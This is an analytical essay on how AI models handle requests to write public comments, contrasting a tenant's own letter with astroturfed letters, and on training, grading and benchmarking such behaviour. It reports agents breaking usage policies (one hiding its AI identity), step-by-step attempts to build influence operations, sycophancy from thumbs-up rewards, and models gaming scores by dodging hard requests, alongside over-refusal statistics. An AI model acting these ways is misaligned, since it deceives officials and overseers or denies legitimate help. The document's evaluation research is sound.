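Suppose the housing office publishes an "AI-simulated consultation with disabled tenants", with that label on every page, and then adopts a three-day notice period. No reader is misled about who took part, so Anthropic's bans on fake personas, hidden sponsors and concealed artificial origin don't apply. Neither does California's new law, which forbids using AI to *falsely* represent that a person took part.

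Anthropic has stricter requirements for what it calls high-risk uses, but these probably don't fill the gap. If a landlord uses Claude to decide whether to end a tenancy, a qualified person must review the recommendation, and the tenant must be told that AI was involved. The requirements leave out business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual, so a city that relies on Claude's forecast to shorten the notice for all tenants appears not to need a human reviewer.

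OpenAI's red line against eroding participation comes closest to covering the case, since a city that replaces meetings with simulations does this even if it clearly labels the simulations. But OpenAI put its red lines in the overview of the 2025 specification, which it wrote mainly for human readers, rather than among the direct instructions to the model. Even if the red line were an instruction, the model would still have to judge whether a planner's list of objections erodes participation or prepares for it.

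The rules can also be too broad for honest users. If a union sends officials 300 letters that a model drafted from its members' statements, it is unclear whether the letters "conceal their artificial origin", since the members supplied the facts and opinions but the model wrote the sentences. Anthropic also forbids customers to "submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution", which could be stretched to cover the tenant's letter. That rule appears beside plagiarism in a list of fraudulent practices, so Anthropic probably didn't intend it to cover her letter, but a model trained on the wording alone might refuse to help her.

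### Five questions in order

The procedure below is our own inference from the evidence and arguments so far. No company has adopted it, and nobody has tested it. For each request, a model would work through these questions:

1. Has an identified person asked for this text, and will they approve it before anyone relies on it?
2. Will the eventual reader take it as the participation of real people?
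3. Does it state experiences or opinions that nobody supplied?
4. Could somebody ask the people it describes?
5. What happens to those people if it is wrong?

The model should consider consent first because it distinguishes the tenant's request from the consultant's. If the model started with what the reader will believe, it would have to treat both requests alike, since city officials will take both letters as coming from real people. The tenant's approval makes that belief true of her letter. Once the model knows that she wants the letter and will read it before sending it, it only has to make sure that it has added nothing of its own and that she can check the draft. She doesn't have to prove who she is, and she can stay anonymous if the city allows it.

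If nobody has approved the text, the model needs to consider who will read it and what they will think it is. If a reader will count it as participation, the model should decline to write it, even if it could predict the tenants' views perfectly. The model should apply this rule before considering accuracy, because otherwise a sufficiently accurate model would be allowed to forge testimony. It should also consider readers other than the person asking, since the planner's list may end up in the consultation file.

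The question about invented details comes third because whether they are acceptable depends on the first two answers. The facilitator needs invented details, such as a cold January, for her fictional tenant. In a real tenant's letter, the model should remove any such detail that the tenant didn't mention, or ask her about it. In a description of a group, it should cite sources for what people have said and mark the rest as guesses.

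After dealing with deception, the model should consider whether the people concerned can be reached, because the remaining danger is that officials will use an honest document instead of asking them. If somebody could reach them, the model should offer to help with that, for example by drafting questions or a leaflet, and should not call its own output a consultation. If they have died or can't communicate, a labelled estimate based on what they said in the past, or on what their relatives say, may be the best available. This question should come after the one about deception, because otherwise the fact that someone can't be reached might seem to excuse writing a statement in their name.

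The model should consider the stakes last because they determine how much care to take, not whether the request is legitimate. A model that weighed them first could excuse a forged comment on the ground that one more will hardly matter. It might also hesitate to help the tenant, who has the most to lose, when the high stakes are a reason to help her carefully. A mistaken question in a rehearsal wastes a few minutes, but someone could be left in an unheated flat if the model wrongly predicts that disabled tenants can manage on three days' notice.

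Only the question about readers leads the model to decline a whole request. The others change the text or attach conditions to it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason for this restraint. If OpenAI trained models to follow only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very large scale. People should settle whether three days is fair and whether the city owes its tenants a hearing. The model doesn't need a view on whether the consultant's group is right about the heating rule to see that officials would be misled about who had written to them.

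### Eight requests

The table applies the questions to the four requests in the heating case and to four others.

| Request | The model's reply |
|---|---|
| A tenant pastes in her complaint, half of it in Portuguese, and wants a letter in good English | Here is your letter, with a Portuguese version so that you can check it. Where did you stay when you couldn't go to your sister's? |
| A planner wants the objections that disabled tenants may raise | Here are nine objections, six of them with sources. The other three are guesses, so I have written them as questions to put to tenants. |
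| A facilitator wants to rehearse with a simulated tenant | I'll play an invented tenant until you tell me to stop. Her views may not be typical. |
| A consultant wants 5,000 letters from tenants whom nobody has asked | I can't write as tenants who haven't asked for a letter. I can draft your group's own submission and a notice inviting tenants to write. |
| A union wants letters made from 300 members' signed statements | I'll draft each letter only from that member's statement. Please have each member approve theirs before you send it. |
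| A pollster wants 1,000 respondents for a poll she will publish | I can't supply respondents, because nobody would have answered. I can test your questionnaire and help you plan a sample of real people. |
| An official wants a summary of a consultation that never took place | I can't summarise it, because it didn't happen. I can list likely objections with sources and plan a two-week consultation. |
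| A user tells an agent to file her comment through an agency's portal | I've filled in the form with the text you approved. Please check it before I submit it, because the agency may publish it. |

The tenant's approval means little if she can't read the draft easily. A Portuguese version lets her notice if the model has softened her demand to keep fourteen days. If she asks the model to add a hospital visit that never happened, it should leave that out and help with everything else. A formal legal claim against her landlord would need more care than a comment to the city. Under Anthropic's policy, an advice service that uses Claude to prepare legal documents for people to file must have a qualified person review them first.

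When helping the planner, the model should write forecasts in the third person and leave out invented quotations, which takes almost nothing away from the planner. Each sentence then still reads as a forecast if someone copies it into a memo without the warning at the top of the page. "Disabled tenants may object that accessible shelter is hard to find" is still honest in the memo, but an invented quotation such as "I could not go to my sister's" becomes false testimony.

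The facilitator needs only one reminder that the tenant in her rehearsal is fictional, since she already knows it and a warning in every reply would ruin the exercise. If she later asks for a transcript to attach to the minutes, some readers may think a real tenant spoke. The model should then put "rehearsal" in the title and mark each of the tenant's lines as invented.

The offer is the useful part of the answer for the consultant, because the group can argue its case under its own name, and good evidence may count for more with officials than the number of letters. The consultant might then ask for a sample letter that tenants can adapt. The model can write one, as long as it leaves a blank for each tenant to describe what happened to them. If it filled the blank with a convincing story about a broken boiler, some tenants would probably sign the letter unchanged.

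The union's request is legitimate but easy to get wrong. Its members signed statements, not letters, possibly for another purpose, such as a grievance against their employer. If the model added an unsupported claim to 5 per cent of the drafts, fifteen members would tell the city something they never said, and a union officer who read ten letters at random would miss all fifteen about 59 per cent of the time. Each member therefore has to check their own letter. The model also shouldn't vary the wording to make the letters look unconnected. A covering note that names the union and mentions the AI drafting would remove any doubt under Anthropic's rules, and the union could save everyone time by sending one submission with the 300 statements attached.

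If the pollster offers to label her results as a simulation, she need not deceive anyone. The model could then help her, provided she calls the results a simulation in the title, states in the text that no humans answered, and puts the word "simulated" in the same sentence as each figure. The last condition matters because journalists repeat figures without the notes on method, as happened with Heartland Forward's 88 per cent. The model should still not produce figures about experiences, such as the share of tenants who fell ill in the cold, because simulated tenants haven't had any.

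The official's request is harder to judge if he openly asks for a simulated consultation, labelled as such. There is a reasonable case for declining, since Luo and colleagues describe how such a document can gradually replace a meeting. But the model doesn't know whether the city has a duty to consult or whether staff have already met the tenants, and an official who gets no answer may decide with even less information. It seems better for the model to write the forecast, label it as one, state that no tenant contributed, and suggest how to reach the tenants on the housing register. A city could still misuse the forecast, but it would have to do so openly, and tenants could see that nobody had asked them.

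A comment filed by an agent can be difficult to withdraw once it is published. Anthropic makes users responsible for what their agents do through browsers and other tools. If the portal has a step to confirm that a human is submitting the comment, the agent should leave that step to the user. If a user can't complete it because of a disability, the agent can help them ask the agency for another way to comment.

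If the user instead gives the agent a spreadsheet of 400 names and comments, the agent should ask for a record of each person's approval and submit nothing for anyone who hasn't given it. Mowshowitz reports two additions to OpenAI's specification that would help. Under the first, the model should not get round a restriction by delegating the task, for example to another agent. Under the second, it should by default treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation. An agent that assumed the portal was a test site could put 400 false comments on the public record.

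### What refusing costs

People without paid lobbyists lose most when a model refuses to help. A landlords' association still has a policy officer if an assistant turns it down, but a tenant may have nobody else to ask before a deadline. Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request because it resembles an illegitimate one, and Anthropic's 2024 ban on lobbying shows how a company with good intentions can build it into a policy.

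Suppose 1,000 people each ask for one first-person letter about the heating rule, and ten of them work for the consultant. Refusing everyone would deny help to 990 tenants to prevent ten false letters. Ten false letters would do some harm, but far less than 5,000 would. A model can therefore be lenient about a single letter and strict about a large batch. This objection affects the procedure more than any other, and it is why consent comes first and why the model takes one person's word about one letter.

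The model also can't check whether the person is telling the truth. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, why they are asking or how they will use the text. The consultant could open 5,000 separate chats and claim to be a different tenant in each. Asking "Are you really a tenant?" would make real tenants feel accused without exposing liars, who would also say yes. OpenAI's 2025 specification told the model never to ask about intent just to decide whether to refuse a possibly illicit request.

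An interview is different because the model asks questions, such as where the tenant stayed in January, to write a better letter. Interviews also slow forgery, since 5,000 of them at three minutes each would take someone 250 hours. But the consultant could have a second model invent the answers, so interviews are more useful for keeping honest letters accurate than for preventing forgery.

The agency and the AI company are better placed than the model to detect a campaign split across thousands of chats. The agency can send confirmation emails, and the company can look for patterns across accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes banning a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a supposed expert community based in Israel. Investigators started with AI-generated social media posts and found a website of copied and misattributed academic work,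 a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia, and attempts to hide where the operators were. A model asked to write one of the posts would have had access to very little of this evidence.

A company that monitors for coordinated letters to officials may also examine the political writing of honest tenants. It would be less intrusive to check volume and repetition first, and to have staff read the letters only when these patterns suggest a campaign.

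Consent is hard to check, so with large batches, such as the spreadsheet of 400 names, the model should ask for evidence of approval and not assume it. That difficulty is no reason to help when the user has already said that nobody asked the tenants.

A determined consultant who is refused can use another company's model or run one on his own computer. He may not need AI at all, as the fake net neutrality comments showed. This limits what refusals can achieve, but it doesn't oblige a model to do the work, just as a notary needn't certify a false document merely because a less careful notary would.

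How easily forgers can get past a filter does, however, affect how many mistaken refusals we should accept. A strict filter might be worth the burden on honest tenants if it reliably kept forgeries away from officials, but it mainly burdens those tenants if most forgers can get past it within minutes. This is another reason to decline only when the request itself, or what the user has said about it, shows that readers will be misled. The objection also depends on consultants being determined, and some may not be. One who asked for 5,000 letters because it seemed the obvious thing to do might accept a good submission and a notice to tenants instead.

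Speechwriters, lawyers and helpful neighbours all write words that other people sign. No one seems to object, and we rarely expect them to be credited. An AI that helps with a letter does much the same work, which affects the advice on labels. A tenant who has approved her letter shouldn't have to say that AI helped write it unless the agency asks, just as she wouldn't have to name a neighbour who corrected her spelling. A compulsory label might also lead officials to take her less seriously than a landlord whose lawyer wrote his letter.

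A ghostwriter has a client who signs the text and answers questions about it. A writer who produced 5,000 letters for tenants who had never hired her would be a forger, whatever tools she used. She would know how many she had written, but a model that gets the same requests in separate chats may treat each as the first. The comparison with ghostwriters supports helping the tenant but does not justify the consultant's request.

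## Training a model to tell these requests apart

Putting the five questions in a model's instructions does not ensure that the model will follow them. In *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, the Aithos Foundation (2026) gave AI agents office tasks that would break European law, such as collecting a phone customer's lifestyle data for advertisers. When the instructions also included the text of the law and examples of the breaches to avoid, the agents' average compliance rose only from 31 to 44 per cent. The agents had contradictory instructions to do the task and to obey the law. A model faces a similar conflict between the five questions in its instructions and the consultant's request, so developers also train models on their rules.

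### From a written rule to a habit

Training usually starts with example answers, which the model learns to imitate. For some requests, OpenAI's specification gives both a compliant answer and a violating one. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer supplies the plan, while the violating one tells the user to consider the ethics first. For the heating case, a developer could pair the tenant's request with a finished letter as the compliant answer and a lecture on astroturfing as the violating one.

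No set of examples covers every request, so developers also use a grader, often a second model that scores answers against the specification. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the grader OpenAI uses for testing. It reads the specification, the conversation and a short note on what compliance means in that case, then scores the answer from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7. To check the notes, the researchers wrote sample answers, had people label them, and looked for cases where the grader's scores didn't match the labels.

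Reinforcement learning can use such scores to change the model's behaviour. The model writes several answers to one request, the grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the model gives the consultant four answers. The grader might give 1 to a batch of forged letters, 2 to the same batch with a warning on top, 5 to a flat refusal, and 7 to a refusal that offers to draft the group's own submission. After many rounds on many requests, the model should tend to make that offer without being shown the rule.

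Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their full training methods. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says only that the company rewards Claude for responses that reflect chosen values and traits. OpenAI says that different behaviours often need different techniques.

A grader also needs a rule it can apply. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests in which principles from model specifications conflict, and found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities. The tenant's letter could easily involve such a conflict, because "assume good intentions" favours helping her and a ban on astroturfing might not. Unless the developer decides which principle takes priority, two graders could score the same answer differently, and training would push the model toward both helping and declining.

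### Changing one fact at a time

OpenAI warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons. If every forged letter in the examples is about politics and every honest letter is about a refund, a model can score perfectly by refusing anything political, and it would then refuse to help the tenant.

Paired examples are a way to prevent this. The developer writes the same request twice and changes one fact that should change the answer.

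| The request | Version where the model helps | Version where it declines |
|---|---|---|
| Write 300 letters to the city about the heating rule | Each letter will come from a member's signed statement | The user has a list of names and nothing else |
| Answer ten questions as a disabled tenant | The answers are for a rehearsal | The answers will go into the city's survey results |
| Estimate what share of tenants oppose the change | The report will call the figure a simulation | The report will call it a survey of tenants |
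| List the objections disabled tenants may have | The list will stay in the planner's notes | The agency will receive it as the tenants' own submission |

The topic, the group and most of the wording are the same in both versions, so the model can't use them to pick the right answer. Developers would also need pairs in which the answer should stay the same, for example with "landlords" in place of "disabled tenants", or with support for the three days in place of opposition. They could then test the model on subjects absent from its training, such as a school closure. If it learned about consent rather than heating, it should do nearly as well on those subjects.

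Paired examples can also teach the wrong lesson. If consent always appears as the words "they've all agreed", the model will learn to respond to those words, and the consultant will soon learn to type them. For requests involving hundreds of letters, the examples in a pair should therefore differ in whether there is a record of approval. Some examples should include the claim of consent without the record, so that the model learns to ask for the record. The model should still take a tenant at her word when she asks for a single letter.

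To find out what makes models refuse, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models the same political requests and varied whether they concerned China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Models from Chinese developers were much more likely to refuse when the place was China. These models also refused some requests that only criticised the government, although they could distinguish criticism from organising a protest. A developer therefore can't rely on quizzing a model about consent, because a model that can make the right distinction may still not apply it when responding to requests.

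Liu and colleagues only tested models that were already trained. Training on pairs about consent is a proposal, and no one seems to have published an experiment that tries it.

### How closely models follow their makers' rules

*SpecEval*, from 2025, was an early test of whether specifications work. It used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test requests for each of 118 rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Sixteen models answered the requests, and other models judged the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64 per cent of the time. The paper gives GPT-4.1's average on OpenAI's rules as 79 per cent in the introduction and 74 per cent in the results, and GPT-4.1 scored below both figures on avoiding political manipulation. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

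Later OpenAI models have done better on the company's own test of 596 requests. Guo and Wolfe report compliance of 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. But the requests are simple, everyday ones, with none of the tricks a consultant will try after being refused once.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested each rule with a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an adversarial prompt. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's firmest rules in 36 per cent of these trials. Two Claude models broke Anthropic's firmest rules in 0 and 3 per cent, but they broke OpenAI's in about 19 per cent, so part of the gap comes from differences between the two companies' documents. On a matched set of trials, GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 31.7 per cent, compared with 41.5 per cent for GPT-4o.

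Rhodes and Singer left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for content that usage policies prohibit. Rules against deceptive campaigns may well be among them. If so, a broad adherence score might not measure the behaviour that matters most to the tenants.

Agents vary even more. In the Aithos tests, the rate at which agents broke their own maker's usage policy ranged from 2 per cent of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79 per cent for Grok 4.3. One scenario had an assistant book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it was an AI. The foundation used models as judges and did not correct their verdicts on usage policies by hand, partly because the policies are vague.

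The closest thing to a test of the consultant's request is Anthropic's election testing. Anthropic used 300 harmful requests, such as ones for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as ones for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 per cent. Anthropic also simulated longer conversations in which someone tries, step by step, to build an influence operation with fake personas or invented content. In these, the rate of appropriate responses fell to 94 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 90 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. The first test seems closer to a request for a single forged letter, and the second to a campaign of 5,000.

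No published test seems to include requests for fake comments to an agency. Good results on election tests may not carry over, because a model could learn to be careful about voters and candidates but still invent tenants in comments to a housing office. Building a test for this would take fairly little work, since the pairs above could serve as its first questions.

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a proposal from the research organisation GovAI, Chan calls for developers to publish adherence results for every rule in their specifications. Chan also warns that the difference between 95 and 98 per cent may mean little, and that a company under pressure to score well might make its rules vaguer or drop the difficult ones. "Support public participation" would be an easy rule to pass. Publishing results on a harder rule, such as "Write no comment for someone who hasn't asked for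 one", would be much more useful.

### Counting both errors

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested 14 models on risky requests, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an evasive answer and 0 for full help. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00, but only because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. A program that refused every request would have scored the same. The earlier version, *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), acknowledged that refusing everything may not be ideal, but still used the refusal rate as its main measure.

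A test of the model needs to measure two rates. Wrongful help is the share of illegitimate requests that the model fulfils, and over-refusal is the share of legitimate requests that it declines. The figures below are invented results for a test with 100 requests of each kind.

| Model | Wrongful help | Over-refusal | Score if only wrongful help counts | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
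| Refuses everyone | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| Helps everyone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Usually tells them apart | 10% | 4% | 90% | 186 |

Measuring only wrongful help would favour the useless model in the first row, and training on that score would produce it. Measuring only over-refusal would favour the model in the second row, which suits the consultant. Anthropic's election test avoids this by including both kinds of request, but Anthropic publishes one combined figure for each model, so readers can't tell how many of Sonnet 4.6's errors were wrongful help and how many were over-refusal.

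Rhodes and Singer's main score excludes requests that a model declines to engage with, so a model can raise its score by avoiding the hard ones. When they counted every excluded request as a violation, the scores of the three models they compared fell by between 1.3 and 2.9 points, and the ranking stayed the same. But a model trained to maximise the score might avoid far more requests.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that failure rates should be weighted by how often people make each kind of request, and the two rates here also need this weighting. Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 real requests are illegitimate. The model in the third row would wrongly help 10 people and wrongly refuse 396, so its 4 per cent error rate would affect about 40 times as many people as its 10 per cent rate. The harms also differ, since one of the 10 might be asking for 5,000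 letters, and some of the 396 will rephrase and try again. A developer should publish both counts and report large batches separately.

Both rates depend on the requests being labelled correctly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) re-examined ten prompts on political activities that an earlier test had treated as harmful, and found some only borderline. One was a request for persuasive scripts for phoning constituents during a campaign. If a test counts helping with that request as an error, training on the test will teach models to refuse ordinary political work.

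Liu and colleagues found that non-compliance shifted from refusal towards deflection when requests were in Chinese. If a tenant asks for a letter in Portuguese and gets three paragraphs about the importance of housing instead, the test should count that as a refusal.

### How a reward can erase a minority

When the planner asks what tenants think, the model has to predict their opinions, and how those predictions are scored affects whom the model represents. Suppose 60 per cent of disabled tenants would accept seven days' notice and 40 per cent would not. A developer trains the model by picking one of these tenants at random and giving the model 1 point if its answer matches the tenant's and 0 if it doesn't.

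A model that always answers "accept" earns 0.60 on average. A model that answers in proportion, saying "accept" 60 per cent of the time, earns less:

(0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.52

More generally, a model that says "accept" with probability *q* earns 0.4 + 0.2*q*, which rises until *q* = 1. Training therefore removes the 40 per cent from the model's answers, even if the developer has no opinion about tenants. This would produce the flattening found in synthetic surveys, although that could also have other causes.

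The fix is to have the model assign a probability to each possible answer, then score the model by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the tenant's actual answer. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Stated split | Score if the tenant accepts | Score if the tenant doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| 50/50 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
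| 95/5 | −0.05 | −3.00 | −1.23 |

The 95/5 forecast scores slightly higher when the tenant accepts, but far lower when she doesn't. If the true share is *p* and the model's forecast is *q*, the average score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by reporting the true split.

Forecasters have long used this rule, and the mathematics isn't in doubt. It is less certain how much the rule would teach a model about disabled tenants, because it penalizes false confidence heavily but gives little reward for real knowledge of a nearly even split. In the table, an honest 60/40 scores only 0.02 better per answer than an uninformed 50/50. Distinguishing that difference from chance at two standard errors would take roughly 390 real answers, and few cities have that many from disabled tenants on one question.

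It also scores one question at a time, so it can't detect the unrealistic combinations of answers that Kumagae and Kaneko tested for. The planner could use a model with good scores to estimate how many tenants accept seven days and how many distrust the housing office, but the scores don't show whether the model can estimate how many do both.

### When to decline to guess

Sometimes the model has to commit itself, for example when an official asks whether a particular tenant would accept seven days. Suppose the developer gives 1 point for a correct answer, takes away *c* points for a wrong one, and gives nothing for declining. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns on average:

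*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent confident. The threshold is 50 per cent with a penalty of 1 and 90 per cent with a penalty of 9.

In the 60/40 group, guessing "accept" for one tenant has an expected score of 0.6 − (3 × 0.4), or −0.6, so the model should decline. It can still tell the official that about 60 per cent of tenants would accept, since it may be quite sure of that. Many requests for one tenant's opinion could end this way, with the model describing the group's views and suggesting that the official ask the tenant herself.

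The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that assigns 90 per cent confidence to answers that are right 60 per cent of the time will answer when it shouldn't. Somebody also has to choose the penalty, and a company that loses customers when its model declines has a reason to set it low. If the penalty is so high that the model needs 99 per cent confidence, it will hardly ever answer.

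The rule also fails to protect small minorities. If 90 per cent of tenants would accept seven days, that share exceeds the 75 per cent threshold, so the model answers "accept" for everyone, including the 10 per cent who would not.

Neither calculation measures whether the model has permission to answer. A model that predicted every tenant's view perfectly would get a perfect score under both, but the consultant's letters would still be forgeries. If a developer only subtracted some points for missing consent, a model with very accurate predictions might earn them back. It seems safer to score permission first and reward accuracy only on requests the model may properly answer.

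### How graders go wrong

Most of these methods depend on a grader, and changing the grader changes the scores. When Rhodes and Singer had three models from different companies judge the same answers, one system's score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the three judges' rankings of the systems were almost identical. A grader is therefore more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for measuring how often either one follows the rules. It would also be sensible to train with one grader and test with another, since a model may learn to produce answers that only the first grader scores highly.

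People who compare two invented tenants will probably prefer the more convincing voice, with details such as a cold flat and a sister across town. Rewarding vividness would widen the gap that Spangher and colleagues found between sounding like a commenter and making a commenter's points. *SpecEval* describes a related failure in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's specification discouraged this. OpenAI traced the problem partly to an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A better grader for the tenant's letter would receive her own statement and mark every claim in the draft as hers or added, however well the draft was written.

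A grader who sees only the finished letter can miss the deception. *When Detection Fails* (2025) points out that the opinion in an astroturfed message may be true, because the organiser fakes the number of people behind it. Any single letter may therefore contain nothing objectionable. The grader has to know how many letters the user wanted, who asked for them and where they were going.

Disclaimers are easy to reward by mistake. If graders give points for "I am an AI and cannot speak for tenants", the model will add it everywhere, even to the tenant's own letter, and the consultant will delete it. Zeng and colleagues partly addressed this by giving 0 to harmful help even when it came with an ethical warning. *SpecEval* found the opposite error, in which judges marked models down for explaining CPR in an emergency because the written rule called for generic advice and a disclaimer about lack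 of expertise. A grader for these requests could ignore warnings around the text and assess what an official will see after someone has copied it into a memo.

Graders may also reward refusals triggered by a single word. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) examined a small Llama model that refused political prompts unusually often. When the researchers erased the concept "political" from the model's internals, its refusal rate fell by nearly 50 points. If "disabled" or "refugee" also triggered refusals, the people with the most at stake would get less help than others. Swapping the group's name in a pair of requests would reveal this quickly, and a developer should do it in several languages. In Naphade's test, which included Portuguese, most models were somewhat less likely to refuse harmful requests outside English, so a model's errors in English don't reliably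 predict its errors in other languages.

### Who should write and grade the examples

The people who check graders today are mostly researchers and paid participants. Zeng and colleagues tested their automatic grader on a sample that five of them had scored. One expert judged 60 items for Rhodes and Singer, and *SpecEval* recruited people through Prolific, a site for paid research studies. These people can tell whether a model refused, but they are less able to judge whether a disabled tenant would feel that its answer represented her.

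One proposal is to have affected people write and grade the examples themselves. The evidence for it is indirect. Santurkar and colleagues found a liberal, well-educated slant in models tuned with human feedback, as one would expect if the models had picked up their raters' views, though this doesn't prove that they did. In the evacuation project, only someone who knew the real crowd noticed that every simulated person walked at the same speed. OpenAI says it has changed its specification many times in response to public feedback, but those changes were to the written rule, and people who send comments to an AI company aren't necessarily the people its models describe.

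Affected people are the best judges of some things. Only the tenant can say whether a letter contains what she meant, and members of a group can often spot a caricature or recognize an objection that an outsider would think trivial. Membership helps less with other judgments, such as whether a city official would mistake a simulation for a consultation. That depends on how officials read documents, so a former planner may be a better grader.

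Organisers would have to pay graders and give them time. Few *Habermolt* users corrected what their agents had said for them, even with a weekly reminder. Volunteers may also come mostly from organised groups, whose members have already worked out a position. A tenants' association could recruit some graders, and the city could draw others at random from its housing register.

The graders will disagree, and settling their disagreements by majority vote, as is usual, would repeat the mistake in the first reward calculation. If 60 per cent of disabled graders call a description fair and 40 per cent call it insulting, a majority vote records it as fair, and the model is trained as if no one had objected. The developer could instead keep the split and use the logarithmic rule to train the model to predict it. The developer could also have someone read the objections, since one grader in ten may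 have noticed something the other nine missed.

A panel can't give permission for people outside it. If twenty tenants approve of how a model describes them, that doesn't permit the model to write letters in anyone else's name, and a company shouldn't advertise their approval as if it did.

A modest experiment could test whether using disabled tenants as graders would change a model's behaviour. Researchers could have disabled tenants and paid strangers grade the same 200 drafts and descriptions. They would then train two copies of a model, one on each set of grades, and count wrongful help and over-refusal for both on new subjects. A fresh group of tenants, who didn't know which copy had written each letter, would judge whether the letters expressed what they had meant. If the two copies performed about the same, developers could use the cheaper graders for most of the work and save the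 tenants' time for the cases where the two groups had disagreed.
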